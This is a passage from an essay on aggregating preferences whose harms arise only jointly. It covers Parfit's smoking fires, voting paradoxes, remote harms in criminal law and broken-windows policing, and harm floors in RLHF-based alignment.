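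This is good advice for the planner, and easy to follow. Fires put smoke into the air and flutes don't, so she can list whatever produces smoke and apply the joint test to that list. Parfit came to see the need for such information as a weakness in the whole approach. In the 1988 draft he wrote that we often cannot define the group without looking at what each act does, which leads back to judging single acts. But the planner needs to know only that each fire produces smoke. Smoke from one fire harms nobody, so whether there is any harm still depends on the total.

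### About 1.4 × 10^28 smallest groups

Suppose the planner has her list of 100 smoking chimneys and wants to know which ones did the harm. The air would have been clear with 60 fires, so any 40 of the 100 chimneys form a smallest group in Parfit's sense. There are 100!/(40! × 60!), or about 1.4 × 10^28, such groups. There would be far fewer if the number of fires were just above 60.

| Fires burning | Fires in a smallest group | Number of smallest groups |
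|---|---|---|
| 61 | 1 | 61 |
| 62 | 2 | 1,891 |
| 70 | 10 | about 4 × 10^11 |
| 100 | 40 | about 1.4 × 10^28 |

In the bottom row, each fire belongs to exactly 40 percent of the groups, so the rule doesn't single out anybody's preference. It shows only that the fires did harm and that the flute had no part in it. Combining the groups, as Feit does, just gives the planner the same list of 100 she already had. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objected that Parfit presupposes an easy, practical way to assign responsibility for individual acts from the total effects of sets. The total effect in the town doesn't provide a way to do this.

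Listing these groups at a billion a second would take more than 400 billion years, so a system that searches for harmful sets should not try. Finding *one* harmful set is much quicker if the system can estimate the harm from any set, and if adding a preference never reduces that harm. The system starts with the full set and removes each preference in turn, putting it back only if the harm disappears without it. With 100 preferences, this takes about 100 estimates. The harm from the final set depends on every preference in it.

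If the tenants' bleach and descaler are hidden among 98 ordinary household requests, this procedure ends with just those two. In the town it drops the flute and 39 of the fires and ends with 61, the fewest that bring the smoke down. (Parfit's groups have 40 because they contain the fires that would have to go out, whereas this search looks for fires that would do the harm by themselves.)

The harmful set that the search finds may depend on the order in which it considers the preferences. If the household has no other dangerous pair, the search will find the bleach and the descaler in any order. In the town, it keeps the last 61 fires it reaches, so a resident's preference is in the harmful set only because the search reached it late. The system can check for this by repeating the search in another order. If the set changes, the harm did not depend on those particular preferences, and their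 being in the set is no reason to discount them ahead of the others. The joint test does not address who should then go without, which is a question of fairness.

The estimates are likely to be the hard part. Nobody has seen the town with exactly 61 fires, so the planner needs a model of how smoke builds up before she can run the search. The assumption that extra preferences never reduce harm can also fail. One tenant may want to run a gas heater while another wants the windows open. Running the heater is safe with the windows open but not with them closed, so leaving out the second preference would create a harm that the full set did not have.

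### Whether the group's harm counts against its members

Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, argues that the groups make no more difference than their members do. He imagines a journal that rejects any paper if one of its two reviewers recommends rejection. Both reviewers recommend rejecting a paper, and each would have done so whatever the other said. If they hadn't both recommended rejection, one of them still would have, and the journal would still have rejected the paper. So the pair of recommendations left the writer no worse off than he would otherwise have been. Defenders of plural harm reach a different answer because they compare what happened with a world in which neither reviewer recommended rejection.

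This is a serious objection to plural harm as an account of what happened between people who acted independently. If a particular 40 residents had not all lit fires, 39 of them probably still would have, and the smoke would have come down anyway. The objection matters less to a planner, who can refuse all 40 fires and so doesn't have to guess whether all 40 residents would have refrained on their own. If residents light fires without asking her, she loses that option and Petersson's objection applies again.

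Parfit gave up much of his original view. In 1988 he wrote that the two gunmen together act wrongly, but that he had been mistaken to infer that *each* of them does. (He was leaving aside blame, which he thought depends on what each man intended.) He now believed that moral theory never needs to appeal to what groups do, though he thought that doing so might still help people in practice, as a "moral microscope". A driver who fails to repair his exhaust may not care about its tiny effect on each of his neighbours, but he may care that he and other drivers are together making people ill.

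Parfit withdrew the inference from a group's harm to its members' fault, but the joint test doesn't need that inference. A planner can find that 100 fires together do harm, and could change that arrangement, whether or not any resident is at fault.

Vance, in *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*, defends the step that Parfit gave up. He imagines four people pushing a car off a cliff with an innocent person trapped inside, though three would be enough. A passing jogger sees that he will make no difference and joins in. They are all pushing for some light exercise, and none of them wants anyone to die. Vance thinks it is plainly wrong to help them. This case is a better model of harmless preferences than Parfit's torturers, because a wish for exercise is as innocent as a wish for a fire.

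On Vance's principle, it is wrong, other things being equal, to take part in a harmful collective activity if the harm is severe, you intend or at least foresee it, and staying out would not be much of a burden. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong had objected to principles of this kind with the example of a noisy airport, where people miss flights because the crowd drowns out the announcements. A passenger says loudly, "I wish everyone would be quiet." It seems harsh to call that immoral. Vance replies that the objection to joining in is weaker when the harm is less severe or less certain. But if staff have handed out leaflets warning of serious harm, and a courier carrying a kidney misses her flight so that the patient dies, he thinks the remark *is* wrong.

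The severity of the harm matters for the joint test too, because a set fails if it does any harm, however small. Suppose the town's smoke did only 100 units of harm instead of 1,000. The set of 100 fires would still fail, but its total value would be 500 − 100 = 400, against 300 for the 60 fires that do no harm. The planner should then let everyone have a fire. She should cut back to 60 only if the smoke does more than 200 units of harm, the level at which the two arrangements are equally good. When a set fails the joint test, she should therefore compare it with the alternatives and use that comparison to decide whether to refuse anyone.

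The planner can't use Vance's principle to decide how many fires to refuse. When 100 fires are burning, the principle may count against every one, since each resident would give up only 5 units by going without. If all the residents follow it, the town has no fires and a total of zero. When 60 are burning, the group does no harm and nobody does anything wrong.

### From smoke to attitudes

Kernohan (1998), in *Liberalism, Equality, and Cultural Oppression*, extends the argument from visible, measurable smoke to oppressive culture, which is much harder to observe. In an oppressive culture, people share false assumptions about who is entitled to what. Kernohan argues that these assumptions damage people's fundamental interests in self-respect and in knowing what is good for them. He calls this "cultural pollution" because it is diffuse and people do not notice it, and he thinks it is as real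 as environmental pollution.

If only one person in a girl's life assumed that a woman's career matters less than her husband's, she could dismiss it. But if nearly everyone assumes it, including her parents, teachers and employers, she may come to assume it too, and limit her plans without feeling that she has given anything up. That counts as harm on Feinberg's definition if she has a stake in knowing what is good for her, whether or not she feels the loss.

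Such attitudes often appear as preferences, as when an employer would rather promote a man. If he bears women no malice, Harsanyi's filter lets his preference through, and one employer's preference may do too little damage to be detected by a test that judges each preference alone. The harm can also distort the preferences of the people who suffer it. The girl may grow up to ask for less than she would otherwise have wanted and, unlike residents who breathe smoke, may see no reason to complain. An aggregator that adds up what people ask for will treat her lower demands as simply what she prefers.

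Kernohan concludes that a liberal state committed to the moral equality of persons must play a strong role in reforming its culture. On the publisher's page for the book, the philosopher Frank Cunningham calls this challenge "internal to liberalism". Kernohan starts from moral equality, which liberals already accept, so they cannot dismiss him as an opponent of liberalism.

The main liberal reply is that people can think for themselves. Will Kymlicka, a liberal philosopher with whom Kernohan argues, holds that our culture determines the options we start with, but that we can examine them and reject those we find worthless. In *Andrew Kernohan Liberalism, Equality, and Cultural Oppression*, a critical notice of Kernohan's book, Leydet (2000) thinks Kernohan exaggerates how much he and Kymlicka differ. Both accept that culture supplies the background beliefs people use to deliberate, but they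 disagree about how much room this leaves for choice, which Kymlicka emphasises and Kernohan plays down.

Kernohan's book already contains an answer, which has the same form as the case for the joint test. He grants that we could probably evaluate any one of our background beliefs if we had a motive to, but "it does not follow that we could evaluate all of our background beliefs". That seems right, since any examination has to take something for granted. But it may not be enough, because to escape this particular harm, the girl has to examine only her beliefs about what women are entitled to. Kernohan also needs his claim that cultural pollution goes unnoticed, so that she has no motive to examine those beliefs in the first place.

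Whether that is plausible depends on what else she hears. Leydet finds Kernohan's analysis convincing for inegalitarian minorities that can close themselves off from the rest of a liberal society. A girl in a more open community is more likely to meet people who reject the assumption, and even a few of them might give her a reason to question it. Smoke is different because a house without a fire does not clean the air.

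Leydet also questions how Kernohan uses pornography as evidence. Kernohan seems to suppose that because pornography thrives, giving everyone equal access to public debate has not been enough to prevent its harm. Leydet replies that this follows only if pornography is harmful in itself, whereas Kernohan set out to show an accumulative harm to people's interest in knowing their own good. Similarly, a planner who applied the joint test to attitudes could use a survey to find out how many people hold a belief, but would also need evidence of how a belief that widespread affects the people it is about.

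## The view that the combined outcome should be limited and preferences left alone

The harm tests described so far check whether the residents' preferences for fires are harmful, either one at a time or in sets. But the residents also want clean air. A planner who counts both preferences may not need a harm test if she compares whole outcomes instead of deciding on one fire at a time. On this view, filtering is the wrong remedy because the problem lies in deciding on each fire separately, not in the preferences.

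### Sixty fires without a harm test

Suppose the town's smoke affects all 100 residents equally, and each loses 10 units when it comes down. With 100 fires, each resident gains 5 units from her own fire and loses 10 to the smoke, for a net of −5. With 60 fires, the air is clear, so 60 residents have 5 units each and the other 40 have zero. The planner adds up everyone's position in each arrangement, counting every preference in full, and picks one with 60 fires.

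Majority voting gives the same result if the residents compare whole arrangements in pairs. Every resident prefers any arrangement with 60 fires to any smoky one, because she gets at least zero from the first and at most −5 from the second. An arrangement with 60 fires also beats any with fewer, since more residents gain a fire than lose one. All the arrangements with 60 fires tie, so the vote doesn't determine who goes without a fire.

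Adding a harm test to this procedure would count the same harm twice. Suppose a fire is worth 5 units to its owner and does 3 units of harm to a neighbour, who objects to it. Counting both preferences gives +2, so the planner should allow the fire. If the planner first subtracts 3 units from the owner's preference because of the harm, and then also counts the neighbour's objection, the total is −1 and she refuses a fire that does more good than harm.

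The approach works only if the preferences the planner counts reflect the harm to the victims. Residents who don't know that smoke damages their lungs may not object to it, and the planner may never ask people in the next valley. The girl in Kernohan's oppressive culture has learned to ask for too little. The approach also doesn't deal with sadists, but a planner could exclude malicious preferences, as Harsanyi did, and still leave the preferences for fires alone.

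### Voting on one fire at a time

Now suppose the planner holds a separate vote on each fire. Residents who consider a neighbour's fire by itself, or who expect the other 99 to go ahead anyway, have no reason to object to it. The owner votes in favour, everyone else abstains, and the fire passes by one vote to none. The other 99 pass the same way. The town ends up with 100 fires, and every resident is worse off than if there were none.

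The result changes if the residents have no idea which fires will pass. Each of them then sees a 1 in 100 chance that any particular fire will bring down the smoke and make her lose 10 units. She votes for her own fire and against all the others, so every fire loses by 99 votes to one. The same preferences therefore produce 100 fires or none, depending on what the residents guess about the other votes. They would all have preferred a fair chance of a fire to a smoky town, but neither result gives them that chance.

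The ballot fails because the residents' preferences are non-separable: what they want on one question depends on the answer to another. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) gives the example of a voter who wants ham on a pizza only if it already has pineapple. If she doesn't know whether the pineapple will win, she has no principled way to decide how to vote on the ham. A resident is in the same position when she votes on a neighbour's fire without knowing how many others will burn. The paper also notes that voters' preferences are separable more often than not, even on related issues such as abortion access and welfare payments to families, so voting on issues one by one is often less risky than it is in the town.

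Voting theorists call the general form of this failure the paradox of multiple elections. When people vote yes or no on several propositions, the winning combination of results can be the one that the fewest voters chose (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998, *The paradox of multiple elections*). A draft by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker on the same paradox gives an example in which three voters elect a president, a senator and a representative. Each voter picks two Democrats and one Republican, and each picks the Republican for a different office. Democrats win all three offices by two votes to one, although nobody voted for three Democrats.

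That result may be acceptable, because each voter got what she wanted for two offices out of three. Brams and colleagues stress that although the winning combination is nobody's first choice, most voters need not prefer some other combination. The result can be disastrous when preferences are non-separable. Suppose that three villagers vote separately on a swimming pool, a library and a hall, and that the village can afford any two of them but would go bankrupt if it built all three. If each villager votes for a different pair, each building passes by two votes to one and the village goes bankrupt.

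Lacy and Niou (2000) showed in *A Problem with Referendums* that majority votes on separate issues can select an outcome that every voter ranks last, such as bankruptcy for the villagers. This can happen whenever some voters have non-separable preferences.

Brams and colleagues also looked for the paradox in real ballots. In 1990, California voters faced 28 statewide propositions on one ballot. Among about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County, not one matched the county's results on all 28, which is not very surprising because 28 propositions allow about 268 million combinations of yes and no. Three of the propositions make a better test, since they all concerned environmental bonds and allowed only eight combinations. The county's voters approved two of the bonds and rejected the other, a combination that fewer than 6 percent of them had chosen, while 26 percent had voted for all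 three and 25 percent against all three. The ballots record only votes, so they don't show whether anyone was worse off with two bonds than with three or none.

### Asking about whole outcomes

One remedy is to hold the votes in sequence and announce each result before the next vote. Lacy and Niou report that sequential voting, like vote-trading, prevents voters from choosing an outcome they all rank last. In the town, the first 60 fires could pass as before. Everyone would then vote against the 61st, including its owner, who would gain 5 units from the fire and lose 10 to the smoke.

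But a resident whose fire is eightieth in the voting order can foresee this, and has a reason to vote against some earlier fires to keep a place for hers. Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011) studied sequential voting by people who plan ahead this way, and showed that changing the order of the issues cannot completely prevent paradoxes of this kind.

Another remedy is to have people vote on whole combinations. Brams and colleagues suggest letting people approve as many combinations as they like, or rank them, but concede that ranking more than about eight could become a burden. A ballot on 100 fires would have 2^100 combinations. The planner can avoid this by asking residents only how many fires to allow, and then drawing lots for them. With 60 fires, each resident has a 60 percent chance of a fire worth 5 units, so the arrangement is worth 3 units to her. With 100 fires, she is certain to get −5,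 so everybody would vote for 60. This works because the fires are all alike, so it would not help with bleach and descaler.

Voting on separate issues can also go wrong when preferences *are* separable. Suppose five people vote on three issues that matter equally to all of them. Two people vote yes on everything. The other three each vote yes on a different single issue and no on the remaining two. Every issue passes by three votes to two. But the three people who mostly voted no, a majority, each lose on two of the three issues, and would have been happier if every decision had gone the other way. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) calls this Anscombe's paradox, after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. The harm comes from small losses adding up for the same people, as smoke gradually thickens, rather than from a dangerous combination.

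### How training on human feedback combines preferences

Developers of language models also mostly collect preferences one question at a time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two responses to a prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a reward model to score responses in a way that predicts these choices, then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores.

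In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues asked what people should choose between. In principle, people could choose between whole versions of a model by comparing every possible setting of its parameters, but Conitzer and colleagues consider this intractable. They suggest that people could give feedback on whole conversations, long-term interactions with one user, or published principles. Any of these would be closer to choosing between whole outcomes than comparing two responses is.

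Annotators often disagree, so fitting one reward model to all their choices combines their preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on which voting rule this amounts to. If the developer knew how the annotators would compare every pair of responses to a prompt, and could give each response its own score, the standard method would rank the responses by Borda score. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. This ranking tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over responses that some love and others hate.

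Real reward models fall short of that ideal because they use one set of parameters to score every response, so a change that improves one score also alters others. As Halpern and colleagues explain, such a model can give the lower score to a response that *every* annotator prefers, because getting that comparison wrong lets it fit the other comparisons better.

Comparisons also don't show how much people care. An annotator who slightly prefers a response makes the same choice as one who would be badly hurt by the alternative. Halpern and colleagues show that two populations can make each choice equally often and still differ in which response would give them more total welfare. A developer who sees only the choices therefore can't reliably tell which response does more good, or directly see whether the same few people keep losing heavily.

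### The impact vector

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose a way to calculate how a model's decisions affect each person overall. They describe each response by a list of numbers, called features, such as its politeness or level of detail. Each person n has a matching list of weights, θₙ, for how much she values one more unit of each feature.

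Consider a query z with two possible responses, and let α_z be the difference between their features. If the model picks one response with probability p_z and the other with probability 1 − p_z, its impact vector is:

ψ = average over all queries of (p_z − ½) × α_z

The ½ is there because the model is compared with a coin toss between the two responses. The impact vector therefore records how much more or less of each feature the model delivers, on average, than a coin toss would. A person's welfare is the amount of each feature multiplied by the weight she gives it, and then added up:

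Uₙ = θₙ · ψ

For example, suppose a model delivers 0.3 units more politeness than a coin toss and 0.1 units less detail. A user with weights of 2 for politeness and 1 for detail gets 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. A user who dislikes politeness, with weights of −1 for politeness and 2 for detail, gets −1 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = −0.5. She would have been better off with a coin toss, which is what Wojtowicz and colleagues mean by harm.

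Welfare is linear in the impact vector because each person's weights stay the same from one query to the next. Her gain on a single query is (p_z − ½) × (α_z · θₙ). Averaging this gain over all queries gives the same result as averaging the features first and then applying her weights. Similarly, a grocery bill depends on the price and total quantity of each item, not on how many trips the shopper makes.

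This makes the designer's problem much easier, because a person's welfare is a complicated function of the model's parameters but a simple function of its impact. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the possible impacts form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents, and that every impact inside it corresponds to some setting of the parameters. A designer can therefore use standard methods for linear problems to choose an impact, then find parameters that produce it.

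The same mathematics gives a simple description of ordinary RLHF. Let μ_z be the share of annotators' choices on query z that went to the first response. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the trained model has the impact:

ψ = average over all queries of (μ_z − ½) × α_z

This is the earlier formula with the vote share in place of the model's probability. The model therefore affects everyone's average welfare exactly as if it followed the choice of a randomly picked annotator on each query. When annotators always choose the response they value more, this is a separate vote on each query, in which a response with 70 percent of the votes wins 70 percent of the time. The proof assumes that people send the deployed model the same mix of queries that the annotators saw. The result covers only average effects, so the model's answer to a particular query can differ from what the vote on it would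 give.

A vote on each query does badly when a few people care a great deal about something and most people weakly prefer the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, voting this way can lose almost all the achievable welfare. In their data, when every annotator had equal weight and chose with perfect consistency, it fell short of the best possible total welfare by 16 percent for choices about who should receive a kidney, 26 percent for responses from language models, and 42 percent for trolley problems, in which people choose whom a vehicle should hit.

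### A floor under each person's total

A designer who simply maximises total welfare can also leave some people badly off, as long as others gain more. "Harm-bounded alignment", as Wojtowicz and colleagues call it, adds a limit for each person:

maximise Σ wₙUₙ, subject to Uₙ ≥ bₙ for every person n

Here wₙ is the weight the designer gives to person n's welfare, and bₙ is her floor. A floor of zero means the model may not leave her worse off than a coin toss would. The designer could instead let each person lose up to a set fraction of the most she could have gained, or raise the floor as high as possible for the worst-off person.

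The solution to this problem also maximises an ordinary weighted sum with different weights:

maximise Σ (wₙ + ηₙ)Uₙ

The extra weight ηₙ, called a multiplier, is zero for anyone whose welfare is above her floor and can be positive only for someone who is exactly at it. Raising her floor by a small amount reduces the total by ηₙ times that amount. A harm floor keeps everybody's preferences in the calculation and gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise be harmed, whereas a harm test takes weight away from the preferences that do damage.

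A simplified example shows how a floor differs from a limit on each decision. Suppose a system faces ten decisions. Each would make the same woman worse off by 1 unit and each of nine other people better off by 1 unit, so its net value is 8. The starting point is zero, with no decisions taken.

| Rule | Decisions allowed | Her total | Total for each other person | Net welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
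| No limit | 10 | −10 | 10 | 80 |
| She may lose up to 2 on any decision | 10 | −10 | 10 | 80 |
| She may not lose on any decision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She may lose up to 5 in total | 5 | −5 | 5 | 40 |

A tolerance of 2 units per decision doesn't protect her, because no decision harms her by more than 1 unit. A tolerance of zero protects her completely, but then nobody gains anything. A floor of −5 on her total allows five decisions. Her multiplier is 8, because raising the floor to −4 would block one more decision and reduce net welfare by 8 units. Her weight therefore rises from 1 to 9, just enough to balance the nine people who benefit.

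Suppose instead that a different one of the ten people lost each time. Everyone would lose once and gain nine times, finishing 8 units ahead. The floor would allow all ten decisions, while a rule against any loss would still block every one. A floor can therefore allow losses that even out over many decisions, which a test of each decision cannot.

Whether the floor is worth what others give up for it is a moral question. In the example, the nine others give up a total of 45 units to save one woman from losing 5, and a utilitarian would reject that trade. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a "public-spirited" rule, under which a person accepts a loss if the gain to society is large enough in proportion. But each of these decisions has the same ratio of loss to gain, so the rule would allow all of them or none, whether there are ten or a thousand. It therefore doesn't limit how much harm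 can accumulate.

The floor itself has a similar problem, because the model defines Uₙ as an *average* over queries. An average loss of half a unit adds up to 5 units over ten decisions but 500 over a thousand. A designer who wants to limit a person's total loss therefore needs to estimate how many decisions will affect that person, and tighten the average floor as that number grows.

To see how floors would work with real preferences, Wojtowicz and colleagues used the Community Alignment dataset, which contains more than 200,000 comparisons of language model responses by people in five countries. They kept the 2,387 annotators who had made at least 20 comparisons, estimated each one's weights on 15 features, and calculated how well each would fare under different ways of combining their preferences. Maximising total welfare, ordinary RLHF, and giving each annotator an equal chance of deciding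 each left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would have.

With harm floors, nobody fell below the chosen level, but average welfare went down, and stricter floors lowered it further. A small number of people accounted for this loss. Their floors moved the model away from what suited everyone else, and leaving one of these people out of the calculation would have made the others better off.

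These results are calculated from estimated preferences, and nobody has yet used the resulting models in daily life. For language model responses, the estimated weights correctly predicted about three-quarters of the choices the researchers held back for testing. A floor can protect a person only to the extent that the estimate of her preferences is accurate. The annotators were also choosing between texts, so a low score means a person keeps getting responses she likes less. Feinberg would not call that harm unless the person had a stake in the responses beyond wanting them to be different.

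### Losses that do not add up

The impact vector sums the impacts of separate decisions, and each decision adds the same amount whatever the others are. This works for harms that grow gradually. If the town's smoke thickened by the same amount with each fire, the calculation would correctly show that 100 fires harm each resident by 10 units.

The calculation fails for the original town, where the smoke comes down only after the 60th fire. Suppose the planner treats each fire as a separate query and wants to know what 100 fires would do to each resident. The true total for each resident is −5.

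- If she measures each fire by itself, it harms nobody. She calculates a total of +5 for each resident, and a floor of zero lets all 100 fires through.
- If she measures each fire as though exactly 60 others were burning, it costs everybody 10 units. She calculates a total of −995.
- If she spreads the harm evenly over the 100 fires, she gets the right answer for 100. But she also finds that 60 fires would cost each resident 6 units, when in fact the air would be clear.

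No fixed figure for the harm of one fire gives the right total in every case. The same goes for the tenants' bleach and descaler.

Adding more features doesn't solve this. Wojtowicz and colleagues allow features to be as complicated as the designer likes, so a feature could record how many fires are already burning when a request arrives. The request for the 61st fire could then be identified as disastrous. But that request arises only if the system has already granted 60 others. In the model, the mix of queries is given and the designer knows it, whereas here it would depend on the system's own earlier answers.

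The planner can avoid this problem by applying the floor to whole outcomes. With 100 fires every resident is at −5, so a floor of zero rules that arrangement out. With 60 fires nobody is below zero, and no other arrangement that meets the floor has a higher total. Unlike the joint test, the floor would also allow all 100 fires if the smoke did only 100 units of harm, since each resident would still benefit overall. But the planner again needs a model of how smoke builds up, and she can no longer find the answer just by adding up separate decisions.

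### Who sets the floor

Somebody has to choose the floors and the weights, and Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that these choices "concentrate power in whoever sets them". In the example with ten decisions, moving the woman's floor from −5 to −10 doubles both her loss and everybody else's gain. The floors can also differ from person to person, so a designer could give favoured people more protection.

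They answer that ordinary RLHF already involves such choices. A developer who recruits annotators decides whose preferences count and how much, and the resulting model already harms some people more than others. The impact vector makes those effects explicit so that people can contest them. They say that who should make the choices is a question of governance, which they do not address.

The answer is fair as a comparison, since a system without floors is no more neutral than one with them. But people can contest a floor only if they know what it is and can check what the system does to them. A developer who calculates everyone's impact in private can decide precisely who loses, while the people affected may know no more than before. The results on the 2,387 annotators also suggest that a developer may be tempted to leave some people out of the pool. A few people account for most of the average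 welfare lost to the floors, so excluding them can raise the average. People outside the pool have no floor, even if the system affects them. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a representative group when it is not feasible to ask everyone with a stake, and having others speak for small children and animals.

Floors also give people a reason to exaggerate. If the woman in the example reports that each decision harms her by 2 units instead of 1, a floor of −5 allows only two decisions instead of five. She loses 3 fewer units, but net welfare falls from 40 to 16. Ordinary RLHF has a similar weakness. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that an annotator whose choices are partly random can gain by acting as if her preferences were stronger than they are. With a floor, though, the people who gain by exaggerating are those who can pass as the person the system harms most, and the designer has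 to tell them apart from someone who really is.

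## The view that harmless people's preferences should not be discounted

A harm floor leaves every preference at full weight to protect the people who would lose most. Liberals also want to leave preferences alone, but out of fairness to the people who hold them. Suppose a woman who wants a wood fire lives in a town where 50 of her neighbours want one too. All 51 fires can burn without hurting anybody, so an aggregator that uses the joint test counts her preference in full. She then moves to a town where 99 others want fires, and the same aggregator discounts her preference. It now counts for less because of what other people want, even though neither her wish nor her fire has changed.

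A full bus gives nobody a reason to count a passenger's wish to travel for less than other people's wishes, even though whether she gets a seat depends on how many others want one. This answers a possible reply, that scarcity always makes what one person gets depend on what others want.

### Answering for what other people do

Criminal lawyers have developed this objection furthest, because they have to decide when the state may punish conduct that leads to harm only in combination with what others do. Andreas von Hirsch called such harms "remote" and set out a test for them in *Extending the Harm Principle* (1996). As Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, explain, he had three kinds in mind:

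- In abstract endangerment, the law bans something that is usually dangerous and so catches some people for whom it is safe, such as a driver who is over the alcohol limit but knows that she can still drive well.
- With intervening choices, the harm depends on what somebody else goes on to do, as when a thief steals a gun that its owner left in a car.
- The third kind is accumulative harm, as when many people throw rubbish into the same river.

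Lawmakers would normally weigh how serious and likely the harm is against the value of the conduct and the loss of liberty, and then check that a ban would not infringe rights such as privacy. Ferzan (2013), in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*, a review of von Hirsch and Andrew Simester's joint book, reports that they found this method inadequate for remote harms. It treats liberty as one more thing to weigh without setting its weight. They therefore added a requirement of fair imputation, under which the state may criminalise a person's conduct because of a remote harm only if it can fairly hold her responsible for that harm.

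Simester and von Hirsch argue that when harm comes through another person's choice, it can fairly be imputed to someone only if they have "normative involvement" in that choice. Someone who urges or advises a criminal has this involvement, as does someone who supplies a military flamethrower, which has no legitimate use. Someone who merely does something that others may copy does not. Simester and von Hirsch base this requirement on "a fundamental right to be treated as separate individuals".

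The legal scholar Dennis Baker applies a similar requirement to begging in *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms*. Suppose a man who sits quietly with a cup gives criminals the impression that nobody polices the street, and one of them robs a passer-by. Baker argues that it is unfair to punish the beggar for this unintended effect. He would be responsible only if he had knowingly assisted the robbery, intentionally encouraged it or otherwise underwritten it. Baker allows the state to override this constraint only when necessary to prevent extraordinarily grave harm.

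Baker's argument is a better defence of the beggar than of a resident who lights a fire, even though none of the town's residents encourages or helps her neighbours to light theirs. Duff and Marshall point out two ways in which accumulative harm differs from harm through intervening choices. The other contributors do not act because of what one contributor does, and each contributes directly to any harm that results. The beggar robs nobody, but the smoke from a resident's chimney goes into her neighbours' lungs.

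Ferzan thinks Simester and von Hirsch take too narrow a view of when one person can be responsible for what another does. She also notes that existing law sometimes restricts harmless people because of what others might do. For example, a well-trained gun owner who lives alone may have to obey gun controls because somebody could steal the weapon.

Duff and Marshall also separate two ideas that are often both called "the harm principle". The first is that the state has a reason to criminalise conduct that is itself harmful or dangerous, and the second is that it has a reason to criminalise conduct when doing so would prevent harm. The isolated test resembles the first idea, and the joint test resembles the second. A planner who refuses the 61st fire can appeal to the second without claiming that this fire is worse than the other 60. Duff and Marshall think both ideas have a place, but they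 warn that rules against accumulative harm will predictably catch some people who contribute nothing to the risk.

### Broken windows

A test that allows restrictions on harmless people may end up restricting nearly everyone. Harcourt (1999), in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, thought this had already happened in American law. Liberals in the 1960s had used the harm principle to keep the state out of matters such as prostitution, drinking and loitering, arguing that immorality was no reason to ban an activity that harmed nobody else. Over the next 30 years, people who wanted bans began to talk about harm instead of morality, and Harcourt wrote that the principle was soon "collapsing under the weight of its own success".

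Loitering laws are an example of how the argument changed. In the 1960s and 1970s, officials mostly defended these laws as a way to prevent annoyance and idleness, and courts often struck down those that did not distinguish people who were just hanging around from people with criminal plans. When the Supreme Court considered a Jacksonville, Florida, vagrancy law in 1972, Justice William O. Douglas wrote that a presumption that people who loaf or stroll will become criminals was "too precarious for a rule of law".

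Ten years later James Q. Wilson and George Kelling argued in an article called "Broken Windows" that if a neighbourhood tolerates minor disorder, criminals conclude that nobody is in control, while law-abiding residents stay indoors and stop watching the street, so serious crime increases. On this theory, a single beggar may be no threat, but begging, loitering and graffiti together lead to robbery and murder. New York City adopted the theory as policy, and in 1994 its police arrested more than 9,500 prostitutes and clients. Harcourt claims only that the new arguments coincided with such crackdowns, not that they caused them.

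The same reasoning came up in the Supreme Court in 1999, when Chicago unsuccessfully defended a law against loitering in the company of gang members. In his dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that governments often forbid "perfectly harmless activity by millions of perfectly innocent people" because of the risk of harm, and one of his examples was lighting a campfire in a national forest.

Harcourt's main complaint is that the harm principle cannot settle a dispute once both sides can point to some harm. It was only ever a threshold that excluded conduct that harmed nobody, and it provides no way to compare one harm with another. He thinks that Mill, H. L. A. Hart and Feinberg kept the principle under control by also relying on other values, such as human development, the prevention of suffering and respect for persons.

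A defender of the principle could answer that broken windows is just a case of poor evidence. Harcourt's own work supports this answer, since he reanalysed data that others had used to support the theory and found no statistically significant relationship between prostitution and robbery (correlation −0.10). Thacher (2004), in *Order Maintenance Reconsidered*, reports that the most prominent of the later studies found only a modest link between disorder and serious crime, most of it due to shared causes. He adds that this study did not test whether policing disorder reduces crime. In a 2015 talk reported in Columbia Law School's *Shattering Broken Windows* (2015), Harcourt said that the policy had a racially discriminatory impact and that rigorous data did not support it.

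Harcourt does not think better evidence would save the principle, because "some harm attaches to most human activities". But evidence matters a great deal to an aggregator. Begging is supposed to lead to robbery through the beliefs and decisions of strangers, and if that theory is wrong, the beggar has lost something and no robbery has been prevented. It is much easier to check whether smoke from a chimney reaches a neighbour's lungs.

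Thacher agrees with Baker that a stranger's crimes are a weak reason to ban otherwise innocent behaviour. But he thinks some disorder is an accumulative harm whether or not it leads to crime. One person lying on the stairs of a subway station is a minor inconvenience, but many people doing so could shut the station. This harm doesn't depend on a stranger's crime, and each person helps to block the stairs, so neither Baker's argument nor the weak evidence that disorder leads to crime counts against a rule against lying on them.

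### How many preferences belong to a harmful set

The liberal objection and Harcourt's complaint both reflect the worry that almost any preference could fail a joint test. People want to drive to the coast on the first warm Saturday, keep a cat, water the lawn, or move to a pleasant neighbourhood. If enough people get what they want, the result is a traffic jam, fewer songbirds, a dry reservoir, or rents that the old residents cannot pay. The conditions that kept the flute out of the harmful set do not exclude these preferences, because each one contributes to the harm. With 100 fires burning in the town, about 1.4 × 10^28 different groups of 40 residents could clear the air by putting out their fires, and every resident belongs to some of these groups.

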